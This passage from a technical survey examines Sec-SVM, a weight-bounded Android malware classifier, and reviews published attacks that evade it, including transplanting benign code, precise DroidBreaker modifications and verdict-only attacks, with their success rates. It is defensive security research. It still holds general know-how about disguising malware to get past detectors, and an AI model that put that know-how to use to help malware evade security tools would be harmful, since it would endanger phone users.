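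Malware detection also relies more on positive weights. With a bias of −1, an app with no listed features already scores −1, the target for benign apps. A malicious app's weights must then add up to 2 to reach the malware target of 1. That takes at least four features if the upper bound on each weight is 0.5, and at least 20 if it is 0.1. A tight lower bound is less of a problem because the bias can replace some of the negative weights. Both explanations are inferences, since no published test separates them.

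### Clipped weights in a one-layer network

Pierazzi and colleagues retrained Sec-SVM on their own dataset of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. They approximated the linear SVM with a one-layer neural network in PyTorch. The network has one output and computes w·x + b, so its decision rule has the same form as Sec-SVM's. After each training step, they clipped every weight to the range from −k to k.

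Training used only 10,000 features, selected with another penalised linear model, because PyTorch did not support sparse vectors. The search for training settings covered two optimisation methods and a range of training lengths, batch sizes and step sizes. The best combination was stochastic gradient descent with batches of 1,024 apps, a step size of 0.0001 and 75 passes through the training data.

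To choose k, they started from the largest weight and lowered the limit until the weights were distributed much as in the 2017 paper, as long as the AUC fell by no more than 2%. The AUC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate, and it equals the probability that a random malicious app scores higher than a random benign one. The main text of their paper gives k = 0.25, but the appendix gives k = 0.2. For an app with a score of 1, the guaranteed minimum is five changes if k = 0.25 and six if k = 0.2.

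This method is simpler than the 2017 rule because it needs no simulated attacks, but it provides less information. A similar distribution of weights doesn't guarantee similar security. The AUC is also a poor safeguard for a detector that must have few false alarms. False positive rates below 1% account for one hundredth of the area, so a classifier could stop detecting any malware in that range and lose at most 0.01 of AUC. Limiting the loss of detection at a fixed false positive rate would be a better check.

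### The SecML implementation

SecML includes an implementation of Sec-SVM, *CClassifierSecSVM*, which Biggio and Melis wrote in Python from the algorithm they published with their co-authors in 2017. The user can set one upper and one lower bound, and can list the features to which each applies. Features outside the list have no bound on that side. A user could, for example, apply the upper bound only to bytecode features and the lower bound to all features, or bound only features whose meaning drifts, to slow the detector's ageing. But the user can't set two different finite upper bounds, such as 0.5 for calls and 1 for permissions, although the mathematical problem allows them.

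By default the program applies no bounds, so a user who doesn't set them trains an ordinary SVM. Training stops when the objective changes by less than 0.0001, or after 10,000 iterations.

Biggio and Melis's code differs from the published algorithm in several ways. The weights start at zero instead of random values, which should not affect the result of a convex problem. The "random subset" at each iteration is as large as the training set, so each iteration is slower than with a small sample. The line search multiplies the step by a constant, eta, raised to the powers 0, 10, 20, and so on up to 70. If a trial step fails to reduce the objective, the search takes the next step without undoing the failed one.

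A bug also disables most of the line search. When the program stores the stopping tolerance, it overwrites eta's default of 0.5 with the tolerance value, 0.0001. The first multiplier is still 1, but the next is 10⁻⁴⁰, so only the first trial moves the weights noticeably.

This can make the early iterations erratic. For example, a training set might have 1,330 malicious and 28,670 benign apps, with C = 1. All scores start at zero, so every app contributes to the bias's subgradient, which is 27,340. The first step multiplies this by 1/√30,000 and sets the bias to about −158. Clipping keeps the weights in range but doesn't affect the bias, so later iterations must bring the bias back with shrinking steps. They may succeed, but if detection is poor, comparing the result with another solver's can help show whether the bounds are the cause.

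| | Demontis and colleagues | Pierazzi and colleagues | SecML defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | One upper and one lower bound for all features | One limit for both signs, 0.25 or 0.2 | None |
| How to choose them | Detection plus 0.01 times security | Similar weights to 2017, at most 2% loss of AUC | The user decides |
| Apps per step | Random subset | 1,024 | As many as the training set contains |
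| Step size | Shrinks over time, with line search | 0.0001 | Shrinks over time, with little effective line search |
| End of training | Small change in the objective | 75 passes | Small change in the objective, or 10,000 iterations |

### How training and tuning go wrong

Bounds that are too tight prevent the classifier from separating similar apps. Training aims to give malicious apps a score of at least 1 and benign apps a score of at most −1. The bias is the same for both, so the weights must produce a difference of at least 2. If no weight exceeds c in absolute value, a malicious and a benign app must differ in at least 2/c features for both to reach their targets. That is four features for a limit of 0.5, eight for 0.25 and 20 for 0.1. Apps that differ in fewer features can still end up on the correct sides of zero, but at least one of them adds to the hinge loss however long training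 continues. If many weights sit exactly at their bounds and detection is poor even on the training apps, the bounds are probably too tight and should be loosened.

Poor convergence can look similar because it also lowers detection. If convergence is the problem, more iterations or a better step size will improve the objective without any change to the bounds, and different starting points may lead to clearly different weights. The stopping rule can hide poor convergence. After 1,000 iterations, the shrinking factor in the 2017 step size is about one thousandth of its initial value, so the objective may stop changing only because the steps are tiny.

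Without the weight bounds, Sec-SVM should produce the same classifier as a standard SVM solver, so comparing the two is a useful check on the training. Pierazzi and colleagues trained their ordinary SVM with LIBLINEAR, a solver for linear classifiers, but trained their Sec-SVM with the one-layer network. They report that the network converged less well, and attribute Sec-SVM's lower performance partly to this and partly to the bounds. Training the same network without clipping would show how much each contributed. They checked their implementation and its performance with Demontis and colleagues.

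Tuning the bounds for accuracy alone can easily select ones that barely restrict the weights, because it favours tight bounds only if they happen to reduce overfitting. The usual test results don't expose this problem, since they don't measure how easily an attacker can evade the detector. SecML's Android tutorial gives an example, although it uses an ordinary SVM. The detector caught 95% of the malware at a 2% false positive rate. But when the tutorial attacked it by adding features to ten malicious apps, half of them evaded detection after fewer than ten additions. Ten apps are too few for a precise estimate of how often such attacks succeed.

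### Equal bounds or looser bounds for some features

The choice of bounds depends on the application, as Melis and colleagues note, and the bounds can differ between features. A large weight does little harm if an attacker can't exploit it. With every weight capped at 0.5, the toy detector fails once the attacker adds MediaPlayer.start() and removes getSubscriberId(). If the defender instead lets SEND_SMS keep its original weight of 0.9, because the malware needs that permission, the score starts at 1.1. The same two changes then lower it only to 0.1, so the attacker must also add VIBRATE to evade detection.

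But this works only if the defender knows which features are hard to manipulate. If the attacker finds a way to do without SEND_SMS, removing it lowers the score from 1.1 to 0.2, and adding MediaPlayer.start() is then enough to evade detection. That takes two changes, the same as with equal bounds. A mistake could do more harm after retraining. If SEND_SMS alone brings many malicious apps close to the target score, training may give less weight to their other features, and removing SEND_SMS could then help all of them evade detection.

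Demontis and colleagues left individual bounds to future work. They thought equal bounds might be preferable in practice because it may be very hard to tell which features resist manipulation. They did test a more drastic way of favouring such features, a Sec-SVM that used only features from the manifest. Its 10,000 features included 8,904 component names, and it detected significantly less malware than the full version even without an attack. This suggests that discarding features attackers can change harms detection, but it isn't evidence against giving those features tighter bounds.

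Bounds should also distinguish between adding and removing a feature. Permissions are easy to add but may be impossible to remove, so their upper bound could be loose, but their lower bound should stay tight. Requested permissions are the best candidates for this exception because Android enforces them. Component names and hardware declarations are poorer candidates because attackers can change some of them without breaking the app. Only 152 of the 10,000 features in 2017 were requested permissions, so the exception would leave most bounds unchanged.

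## How many features must an attacker change to evade Sec-SVM?

In the 2017 tests, an attacker who knew the weights had to change 15 features per app to bring Sec-SVM's detection rate down to 60%. Two changes per app had the same effect on the ordinary SVM. Demontis and colleagues simulated these attacks on feature vectors and did not build the modified apps. Their results are now dated, because the apps are from 2010 to 2012 and other researchers have since tested Sec-SVM on newer apps and with attacks that produce working malware.

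### The 2017 data and design

The main dataset had 121,329 benign apps and 5,615 malware samples, nearly the same collection as in the original Drebin study. The labels came from VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus scanners. An app counted as malware if at least five scanners flagged it, and as benign if none did. Apps flagged by one to four scanners fit neither definition, so the data probably leave out some of the hardest cases.

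In each of ten runs, Demontis and colleagues drew 60,000 apps at random. They trained the detectors on half and gave the simulated attacker the other half as a surrogate set for estimating the detectors' weights. The remaining 66,944 apps, about 2,960 of them malicious, formed the test set. Because the split ignored dates, a detector could learn from malware newer than the samples it had to detect, which makes all the starting detection rates somewhat optimistic.

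The experiment compared four detectors: the ordinary SVM, MCS-SVM, Sec-SVM, and a Sec-SVM that used only manifest features. The manifest-only version tested whether malware would be harder to disguise as a benign app if the attacker couldn't remove any of the features. Each detector's cut-off gave a 1% false positive rate, and the experiment measured the detection rate as the number of changes per app increased. Without an attack, all but the manifest-only version had similar detection rates.

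They simulated attackers who could only add features and attackers who could also remove bytecode features.

The comparison slightly favours Sec-SVM, because its developers chose its weight bounds partly by using the same kind of simulated attack as in the comparison. The SVM and MCS-SVM had no comparable tuning for security. But security counted for so little in the choice of bounds that the tuning can't explain a large difference.

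### Fifteen changes instead of two

Demontis and colleagues describe the gain as about ten times. They report 15 feature changes for Sec-SVM and 2 for the SVM, a ratio of 7.5. This ratio is imprecise because an attacker can only change whole features. The SVM's detection rate may have fallen past 60% anywhere between the first change and the second, and Sec-SVM's anywhere between the fourteenth and the fifteenth. A factor of ten is therefore possible, but the published figures support 7.5.

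At a detection rate of 60%, most malware is still detected. If a detector's rate falls from 95% to 60%, about 37% of the malware it initially caught now evades it. The typical malicious app therefore needs more than two changes to evade the SVM and more than 15 to evade Sec-SVM.

The gain is larger than expected from the weights alone. The largest weight is about 2.5 in the SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. If malware had the same scores under both detectors, and every change lowered the score by the largest weight, evading Sec-SVM would require about five times as many changes. But few changes are likely to lower the Sec-SVM score by the full 0.5, because that requires removing a bytecode feature whose weight is at the upper bound. Malware may also score further above the cut-off under Sec-SVM than under the SVM. Demontis and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

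The count also depends on the set-up. In *Adversarial Patterns* (2022), an ordinary SVM trained on 12,000 benign and 550 malicious Drebin apps lost half its accuracy after the attacker added 12 features. That attacker could not remove features, and the experiment measured accuracy rather than detection at a fixed false positive rate. Since neither 2 nor 12 is a fixed property of the SVM, the 2017 result is useful for comparing detectors under the same conditions.

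Detectors are now expected to withstand more feature changes. The 2025 competition described in *DeepTrust* (2025) ranks them by their detection rate after 100 changes and uses the rates after 50 and 25 changes to break ties.

### From adding rare features to removing common ones

Demontis and colleagues listed the features that the perfect-knowledge attack changed most often when it could both add and remove features. The last three columns show how likely the attack was to change each feature, averaged over attacks of different sizes.

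| Feature | Malware that has it | Change | SVM | MCS-SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| getDisplayMessageBody() | 2.4% | Add | 89.6% | 4.0% | under 0.03% |
| USE_CREDENTIALS permission | 0.05% | Add | 65.8% | 67.6% | under 0.03% |
| WRITE_OWNER_DATA permission | 0.5% | Add | 64.8% | 49.2% | under 0.03% |
| SENDTO intent | 0.7% | Add | 55.7% | 60.4% | under 0.03% |
| getNetworkOperator() | 46.4% | Remove | 36.1% | 43.1% | 39.9% |
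| getSystemService() | 93.4% | Remove | under 3.5% | under 0.12% | 11.0% |
| getExtraInfo() | 24.8% | Remove | 19.3% | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| AndroidSDKProvider service | 10.8% | Remove | 6.8% | 4.2% | 5.1% |

Against the SVM, the attack mostly adds features that are rare in malware. The attacker can add a feature found in only 2.4% of malware to the other 97.6%, so the same few features with large negative weights help with almost every sample.

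Against Sec-SVM, the attack makes none of the four additions in the table within its first 200 changes, because the tighter limit on negative weights means they lower the score too little. It removes features instead. Since almost all of Sec-SVM's weights have a similar size, the features removed most often are largely those that are common in malware. The attacker can remove getNetworkOperator() only from the 46.4% of samples that have it, and so has to adapt the changes more to each app.

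Either the label or the handling of the AndroidSDKProvider feature may be wrong. Its prefix marks it as a service, which Drebin reads from the manifest, and the attack was not supposed to remove manifest features. However, the published table lists it with the suspicious calls. The overall pattern doesn't depend on this entry.

The bounds also suggest that removing features can lower a score much more than adding them. If the bounds were 0.5 and −0.1, as the largest weight implies, 15 removals could lower a score by up to 7.5, while 15 additions could lower it by at most 1.5. An attacker who could only add features would need at least 75 additions to match 15 removals at full weight. Demontis and colleagues plot separate curves for attackers who can remove features and those who can't, but they don't specify which the counts of 2 and 15 refer to.

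### Do even explanations predict robustness?

Simulating attacks takes time, especially against non-linear detectors. A quicker check could be to explain the detector's decisions by assigning each feature a relevance, its contribution to the decision, and measure how evenly relevance is spread across features. Melis and colleagues proposed this evenness as an indicator of robustness.

The experiments used the Drebin data and a newer collection of 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. Each of five runs trained the classifiers on 60,000 random apps and tested them on the rest. Four classifiers were linear (an ordinary SVM, Sec-SVM, logistic regression and ridge regression), and the fifth was an SVM with a nonlinear RBF kernel. Sec-SVM had the same limit on the size of positive and negative weights, typically 0.25. The attacks used 1,000 malware samples, and the attacker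 knew each classifier but could only add features.

On both datasets, evading Sec-SVM took more than 20 additions on average. This count isn't directly comparable with the 15 changes from 2017, because the bounds, the attacker's options and the way of counting all differ. Still, the result shows that Sec-SVM's advantage was not limited to the oldest apps.

Melis and colleagues measured evenness in two ways, each using the 1,000 largest relevance values. One is the measure E from the discussion of evenness above, applied to relevance instead of weights. The other is

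E₁ = 2 / (m − 1) · (m − F(1) − F(2) − … − F(m))

where m is the number of relevance values and F(k) is the share of the total absolute relevance that belongs to the k largest. Suppose four features have relevance 4, 2, 1 and 1. The shares are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, so E₁ is 0.58, while E is 0.5. Like E, E₁ equals 1 if all the values are the same size, but it takes account of the whole distribution.

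The robustness measure is the average of e^(−loss) over attacks of increasing size, where the loss is the classifier's loss on the attacked app. With the hinge loss, an attacked app that still scores 1 or more contributes 1, one that scores 0 contributes 0.37, and one that scores −1 contributes 0.14. The average therefore depends on how far the attack lowers the score as well as whether the verdict changes.

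The table gives the Pearson correlation between E₁ and robustness. The explanations come from integrated gradients, a method that for these linear classifiers multiplies each weight by the feature's value.

| Classifier | Drebin data | 2014–2016 data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 0.89 | 0.88 |
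| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Evenness helps predict robustness, but less well for the linear classifiers on newer apps. A correlation of 0.61 means that evenness accounts for about 37% of the variation in robustness between apps, and a correlation of 0.18 means about 3%. Melis and colleagues say that all the correlations on the newer data have p-values below 0.01, but their table gives only p < 0.1 for this ridge regression result.

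A linear classifier has the same plain gradient for every app, so the gradient's evenness can't distinguish one app from another. For the RBF classifier, evenness was misleading on the newer data, with a correlation of −0.78.

Even with the better explanations, evenness can fail to predict how many features an attacker must add. Sec-SVM's explanation for a FakeInstaller sample, which sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, had an E₁ of 73%, and evading detection took 31 additions. For a Plankton sample, E₁ was only 63%, but evasion took 39 additions. Evenness uses absolute values, so it ignores whether contributions cancel out. For example, an app with 30 features at +0.25 gets 7.5 from its weights, while an app with 60 features at +0.25 and 50 at −0.25 gets only 2.5. Both have perfectly even explanations, but the second app is much easier to push below the cut-off.

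Melis and colleagues also compared average evenness with the mean detection rate after 1 to 50 additions and found a significant connection in most cases. They suggest that designers could use evenness to choose a robust classifier without simulating attacks. But by their description, they computed the explanations on the attacked versions of the apps. A convincing test would involve computing them on unmodified malware and then checking how well their evenness predicts detection rates under later attacks.

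### Attackers who have to estimate the weights

In the 2017 experiments, the limited-knowledge attacker trained a substitute detector on a surrogate set as large as the real training set and from the same collection, so the two detectors probably had similar weights. A real attacker with older or fewer apps would estimate the target detector's weights less accurately.

Demontis and colleagues plot these results as curves and give no percentages in the text. Sec-SVM's detection rate fell more slowly than the other detectors', most clearly in the perfect-knowledge and limited-knowledge attacks. They concede, though, that its performance against both attacks may be unsatisfying. They recommend retraining often and using training data from varied sources, so that attackers can't learn enough about the current detector.

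Retraining Sec-SVM may help less than has been suggested. If most of its weights have nearly the same size, an attacker often needs to know only which features count towards malware and which count against it. That is less likely to change between versions than the exact ranking of the weights.

The mimicry attack, which relies on feature frequencies alone, was less effective for a given number of changes. It considers each feature separately, but the detector's weights also depend on which features occur together. If two calls nearly always appear in the same apps and both are much more common in malware than in benign apps, the detector may give most of the weight to one, so removing the other would do little to evade detection.

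### Commercial obfuscation

To simulate an attacker who knows nothing about the detector, Demontis and colleagues used about 1,500 malware samples from two other archives, MalGenome and Contagio. DexGuard, a commercial tool that protects legitimate apps from reverse engineering, had transformed each sample in seven ways, producing about 10,500 obfuscated samples. Four transformations were basic, and the other three were combinations of those four.

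| Obfuscation | What it does | Effect on Drebin's features |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Renames the app's own classes and methods, and some components | Small, because Android's functions keep their names |
| String encryption | Encrypts text stored in the code | Tends to hide network addresses |
| Reflection | Replaces direct calls with indirect ones | Small, because the names of the functions stay readable |
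| Class encryption | Encrypts most of the app's classes until it runs | Changes many restricted and suspicious calls |

At a 1% false positive rate, the detection rate never fell below 90%. Class encryption was the most effective of the basic transformations, but it left the manifest features mostly intact. Sec-SVM performed about as well as MCS-SVM, while the ordinary SVM and the manifest-only Sec-SVM usually detected less malware.

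This is good evidence that general-purpose obfuscation doesn't defeat a Drebin-style detector. It is much weaker evidence that bounding the weights helps, since the ordinary SVM was also robust. The result may also slightly overstate robustness. Some of the samples were also in the Drebin dataset, so a detector may have trained on the original version of malware whose obfuscated version it was later tested on.

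The test excluded packers, tools that can hide all of an app's code until it runs. Demontis and colleagues accept that packers might completely evade static analysis, whatever weights the classifier uses. They argue that the code needed to load hidden classes leaves traces, which could prompt the defender to run the app and observe its behaviour.

### When malware has the same features as a benign app

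After many changes, the mimicry attack made malware very similar to benign apps, even though it never removed a manifest feature. Demontis and colleagues measured this similarity by comparing the average share of features present in each of Drebin's eight feature sets.

If a malicious app and a benign app have the same feature vector, every detector that uses only the vector gives them the same score, so neither changing the weights nor replacing the linear classifier with a neural network can separate them. If the attacked malware has the same distribution of vectors as the benign apps, any cut-off flags the same share of both, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate catches 1% of the attacked malware. If 90% of the malware matches the benign distribution and the detector catches the rest, the overall detection rate is 10.9%.

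Similar averages don't prove that the attack went this far. Two groups can have the same share of permissions, for example, but different permissions. The averages show that the attacked malware became more like the benign apps, and identical vectors would be the limit of that change.

A linear detector usually fails well before a malicious app's feature vector becomes identical to a benign app's, because added benign features can outweigh the malicious features that remain, as Herzog and colleagues point out. Weight bounds delay this failure, but no scoring rule can separate identical vectors. To tell such apps apart, the detector needs other features, preferably ones that are harder for attackers to manipulate, as Demontis and colleagues also conclude.

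### Are many changes difficult in practice?

Demontis and colleagues argue that malware can evade Sec-SVM only after extensive modification, which is hard to do without breaking the app and can leave visible signs of manipulation.

These obstacles are real, but the 2017 experiments don't measure them. The simulation treats 15 changes as 15 independent, equally easy edits to a vector. But one edit to an app can change several features, so an attack that needs seven times as many feature changes may not need seven times as much work. Pierazzi and colleagues tested this in 2019 by attacking both the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM with modified apps.

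## Does that extra cost stop attackers who modify working apps?

Weight bounds have not stopped attackers who know the detector's weights or can estimate them well. In three studies, researchers attacked Sec-SVM with realistic app modifications, and their strongest attacks evaded it almost every time. These attacks had to change more features than they would against an ordinary SVM, but this took little extra work. In one of the studies, the bounds slowed down attackers who chose their modifications less well.

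### Inserted code brings several features at once

The inequality K > s/c counts features, but an attacker who modifies a real app inserts pieces of code. Each piece usually adds side-effect features along with the one the attacker wanted.

Let r be the vector of features that a piece of code contains. After the attacker inserts it into an app with vector x, the app has every feature that was in x or r. The score changes by

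Σ wₖ over all features k with rₖ = 1 and xₖ = 0

Added code changes an app's score only through features the app didn't already have. The same code can therefore lower one app's score a lot and another's hardly at all.

Suppose no weight is below −v and no piece of code adds more than m new features. Each insertion then lowers the score by at most m·v, so an attacker needs more than s/(m·v) insertions to disguise an app with score s. If the score is 1.2 and the lower bound on weights is −0.1, the attacker must add at least 13 features. If each piece of code adds up to five, three insertions may be enough. Tightening the bound raises both numbers, but it doesn't limit how many features a piece of code can add.

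If the bounds are 0.5 and −0.1, as they probably were in 2017, one side-effect feature at the upper bound cancels five useful features at the lower bound. Inserted code may therefore be less effective with unequal bounds than with equal ones. Pierazzi and colleagues used the same limit for positive and negative weights, so their results don't show whether this happens in practice.

### What makes a modified app realistic

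How much work each insertion takes depends on what the attacker has to preserve. Pierazzi and colleagues designed an attack to meet four conditions they set. It copies code from benign apps into malware, a technique called software transplantation.

| Condition | How the transplantation attack addresses it |
|---|---|
| A program can make the change | It only adds code and never removes any |
| The app keeps its behaviour | The added code never runs |
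| The app looks plausible | The added code comes from real apps, along with the code it depends on |
| The change survives automatic clean-up | Static analysis cannot easily tell that the added code never runs |

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the second condition refers to a set of tests, and the result is only as reliable as those tests. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and ran each modified app on an emulator, a simulated phone. They said this checked that they had not fundamentally damaged the app. They argued that code from real apps is plausible by construction, and did not ask human analysts to judge plausibility.

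Their theory also explains when simulated attacks on vectors accurately predict attacks on apps. If the attacker can reproduce every permitted vector change in a real app without side effects, each successful attack on a vector has a matching attack on the app. This condition usually isn't met, mainly because of side effects.

### The transplantation attack

Pierazzi and colleagues used 152,632 benign apps and 17,625 malicious ones from 2017 and 2018, taken from AndroZoo, a large research archive. They trained an ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM on a random 66% of the apps and attacked malware from the rest. A random split makes the attacked malware similar to the training malware, which they considered the most difficult case for an attacker. They used only one split because the experiments took about a month, so they could not measure how much results varied between splits.

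The attacker has perfect knowledge. For each malicious app, the attack program estimates how much each available piece of benign code would lower the score, taking known side effects into account. It then adds pieces until the app's score falls below zero. To keep the app inconspicuous, no piece may add more than one new permission or any permission that Android classifies as dangerous. A high-confidence version of the attack continues until the score is well within the range of benign apps.

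| | SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Malware in the test set | 5,952 | 5,952 |
| Detected before the attack | 5,330 | 4,108 |
| Modified without a tool error, basic attack | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Modified without a tool error, high-confidence attack | 85% | 73.3% |
| Evaded detection, among apps modified without an error | 100% | 100% |

The 100% success rate excludes malware that the detector already missed, since an attacker has no need to modify it. It also excludes apps on which FlowDroid, the program-analysis tool that inserts the code, failed with an error. If these errors count as failed attacks, the basic attack succeeds against the SVM in 89.5% of cases and against Sec-SVM in 80.4%.

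Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the errors to bugs in a research prototype, which a determined attacker could fix. But errors were more common in attacks on Sec-SVM and in high-confidence attacks, both of which require adding more features. The extra insertions probably gave the tool more chances to fail, much as Demontis and colleagues had expected. The weight bounds may not explain the whole difference of nine percentage points, however, because the two groups of apps differed, each containing only the malware its detector had caught.

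Apart from these errors, evading Sec-SVM was little harder than evading the ordinary SVM. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes. Apps modified to evade Sec-SVM tended to have higher values than benign apps on various statistics, but the vast majority stayed within the range that covers 99.7% of benign apps. They differed little from apps modified to evade the ordinary SVM.

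Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting changed features, as the 2017 experiments did, overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness. The running times support this conclusion well, since a computer does the extra work while the attacker waits. The statistics are weaker evidence, because an app can be unremarkable in size and complexity and still contain code that an analyst would find strange. Pierazzi and colleagues call this statistical comparison qualitative.

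The bounds could still defeat attackers with less reliable tools. Pierazzi and colleagues thought that an earlier transplantation method, which Yang and colleagues published in 2017, would probably fail against Sec-SVM because it broke most of the apps it modified. The apps failed after ten or more modifications on average, so an attack that needs only one or two changes can still succeed with such a tool.

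### Why 50 features is not comparable with 15

Pierazzi and colleagues report that evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 feature changes on average. In the 2017 experiments, 15 changes lowered its detection rate to 60%. The difference between these figures doesn't mean Sec-SVM had become three times as hard to evade.

Most malware was still detected after the 15 changes in 2017, whereas the average of more than 50 is for apps that evade detection. The 2017 attacker also picked each feature individually, starting with the most useful. Transplantation also adds features as side effects, and these may have weights near zero or even raise the score. With a weight limit of 0.25, 50 ideal additions could lower a score by 12.5, far more than an app near the training target of 1 would need to evade detection. Many of the added features must therefore contribute little, unless the malware had very high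 scores.

Pierazzi and colleagues also used newer apps than the 2017 study, a different weight limit, and an attacker who could only add code. The strongest attacker in the 2017 study could remove bytecode features as well, and the detection cut-off in that study was set to give a 1% false positive rate.

### Modifications with few side effects

An attacker who can change features more precisely needs to change far fewer than 50. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) replaces transplantation with smaller modifications, some of which add a feature, such as a permission or an API call, while others hide one the app already has. Four of the researchers, including Biggio, had helped develop Sec-SVM.

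In the perfect-knowledge test, the detectors used 10,000 Drebin features and were trained on 89,335 apps from 2014 to 2017. The researchers left out apps protected by packers, then attacked 100 malicious apps from 2018 that the detectors had caught. The attack could change up to 50 features per app.

Scano and colleagues evaded both detectors every time, changing an average of 1.0 features against the ordinary SVM and 6.2 against Sec-SVM. A simulated attack that could edit the feature vector directly needed the same number of changes, so having to modify a real app did not increase that number. Pierazzi and colleagues had argued that there is generally no way to calculate side effects in advance. Scano and colleagues could do so for the Drebin features because their modifications were small enough to match each one to the features it would change.

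They also repaired the transplantation attack's code and reran the attack on the same detectors. They counted both the features that the attack program predicted would change and those that actually changed in the finished apps.

| Average number of features | SVM | Sec-SVM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Transplantation, expected changes | 5.0 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Transplantation, actual changes | 20.7 | 26.6 | 1.3 |

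Transplantation changed about 16 more features than expected against the SVM and about 13 more against Sec-SVM, because FlowDroid added features while importing other code that the inserted pieces needed. The number of extra features was about the same for both detectors, so it hid most of the difference that the weight bounds made. A precise attacker had to change six times as many features against Sec-SVM as against the SVM, but one who copied large pieces of code had to change only about 30% more.

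Neither ratio directly measures the attacker's work. DroidBreaker made the apps 0.17% larger on average and modified 8.6 of their components, which include permissions, API calls, network addresses and the app's own screens and services. Transplantation made them 24% larger and modified about 914 components, most of which could not have been among the features that changed. If large changes make an app suspicious, an attacker gains much more from a more precise tool than from facing a detector without bounds on its weights.

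The average of 6.2 changes is also well below the 15 that still left most malware detected in 2017. One possible reason is that Scano and colleagues could hide the names of some manifest components, while Demontis and colleagues did not allow any manifest features to be removed. The two studies also used different apps and trained their detectors differently. Still, the result shows that evading Sec-SVM can take few changes even when the bounds increase the number several times over.

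### Whether the modified apps still work

Evading a detector is useless if the malware no longer works, so Scano and colleagues tested modified apps more thoroughly than Pierazzi and colleagues had. They ran the original and modified versions on a real phone, interacted with both automatically, and checked for crashes. They also recorded calls to selected Android functions to check that the modified app still used the same ones as the original.

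In these tests, the original program for the transplantation attack produced only four working installation files out of 100 against the SVM and none against Sec-SVM. Scano and colleagues traced this to a conflict between the inserted code and the tool that inserts it. After they fixed it, the program produced all 100 apps for each detector, but none of the 50 they tested would run. After a second repair, all 50 ran, but only 32 also passed the comparison of function calls according to the results table, although the text gives 38.

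These failures cast doubt on how many of the apps in the earlier study would have worked as malware, though they don't necessarily mean that its success rates were wrong. Scano and colleagues found that the program's stability depended heavily on the versions of the Android development tools, and Pierazzi and colleagues had modified most of their apps and tested them on an emulator. But starting without a crash is a much weaker requirement than preserving malicious behaviour, especially for malware that runs in the background.

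With DroidBreaker's own modifications, 46 of 50 apps passed every test. Scano and colleagues attribute the four failures to problems unrelated to the attack. Two apps broke even when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them without changes, and in the other two, the monitoring tool could not record all the calls.

A reliable tool can therefore make the several changes needed to evade Sec-SVM without breaking most apps. The tests don't show whether the extra changes break a few more apps than a single change would, because the researchers combined the results for apps modified to evade either detector.

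Scano and colleagues also dispute two of the four conditions for a realistic attack. They argue that malware need not look plausible to an analyst, because it only has to fool the detector. They point out that no machine-learning detector for Android malware performs the clean-up that attacks are supposed to resist, because identifying unused code reliably is difficult.

This weakens the argument that Demontis and colleagues made for Sec-SVM in 2017. They expected extensive modification to leave visible signs, but such signs protect users only if a person or program looks for them. A defender who checked for unused code might be able to undo some of DroidBreaker's additions, since the added calls never run. Scano and colleagues say that attackers could make their modifications more resistant, but did not test this.

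### Attackers who receive only a verdict

Perfect knowledge is a worst case. McFadden and colleagues tested how the bounds affect an attacker who has to estimate the weights, using 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024. They attacked seven detectors: the ordinary SVM, Sec-SVM, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), and four detectors based on neural networks. The attacker could submit each malicious app up to 20 times and learned only whether the detector labelled it malware or benign.

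To choose modifications, the attacker trained a substitute detector on different apps. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, the substitute used the same algorithm, feature set and training year as the real detector. This attacker resembles the limited-knowledge attacker of 2017, but also had verdicts from the real detector.

McFadden and colleagues compared five ways of choosing modifications:

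- REPLICANT, their own attack, practises on the substitute and learns by trial and error which modifications to make and when to submit the app.
- APG follows the selection rule of Pierazzi and colleagues, but uses the substitute's scores.
- EvadeDroid tries modifications at random and keeps those that lower the substitute's score.
- AdvDroidZero searches through a tree of possible modifications, also guided by the substitute's score.
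- Random choice picks the modifications and the moments of submission at random.

All five attacks used the same collection of code from benign apps, with 3,143 possible modifications for the Drebin features, so differences in success came from how well each attack chose its modifications. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random splits and two training years, and attacked malware from the year after training. They included only malware that every detector had caught, so the SVM and Sec-SVM faced the same apps, unlike in the study by Pierazzi and colleagues. The table shows attack success rates averaged over three feature sets, including Drebin's.

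| Attack | SVM | Sec-SVM | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 99.1% | 98.2% | 0.9 |
| APG | 99.1% | 98.7% | 0.4 |
| EvadeDroid | 84.0% | 73.5% | 10.5 |
| Random choice | 74.2% | 54.3% | 19.9 |
| AdvDroidZero | 73.5% | 53.6% | 19.9 |

The bounds made almost no difference to the two strongest attacks. They protected against the weaker ones, and the share of apps still detected after randomly chosen modifications rose from about 26% to 46%. Among the seven detectors, only DRMD, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, withstood the random-choice attack and AdvDroidZero better than Sec-SVM did.

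An invented example shows why uneven weights help an attacker who inserts code at random. Suppose a malicious app has a score of 1.1 and the attacker inserts ten pieces of code. With the ordinary SVM, 5% of the available pieces lower the score by 1.2 and the rest have no effect. With Sec-SVM, 24% lower it by 0.25. On average, a random piece lowers the score by 0.06 under both detectors. But one piece that lowers the score is enough to evade the SVM, and the chance of inserting at least one is 40%. Evading Sec-SVM takes at least five, which has a 7% chance.

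An attacker who can tell which pieces are useful needs one insertion for the SVM and five for Sec-SVM, and succeeds against both. This is probably why APG loses so little. Its substitute detector was trained on similar apps, so it can identify enough features with negative weights without their exact values. The attacker can also make many modifications before each submission, so needing more of them doesn't necessarily use more of the 20 attempts.

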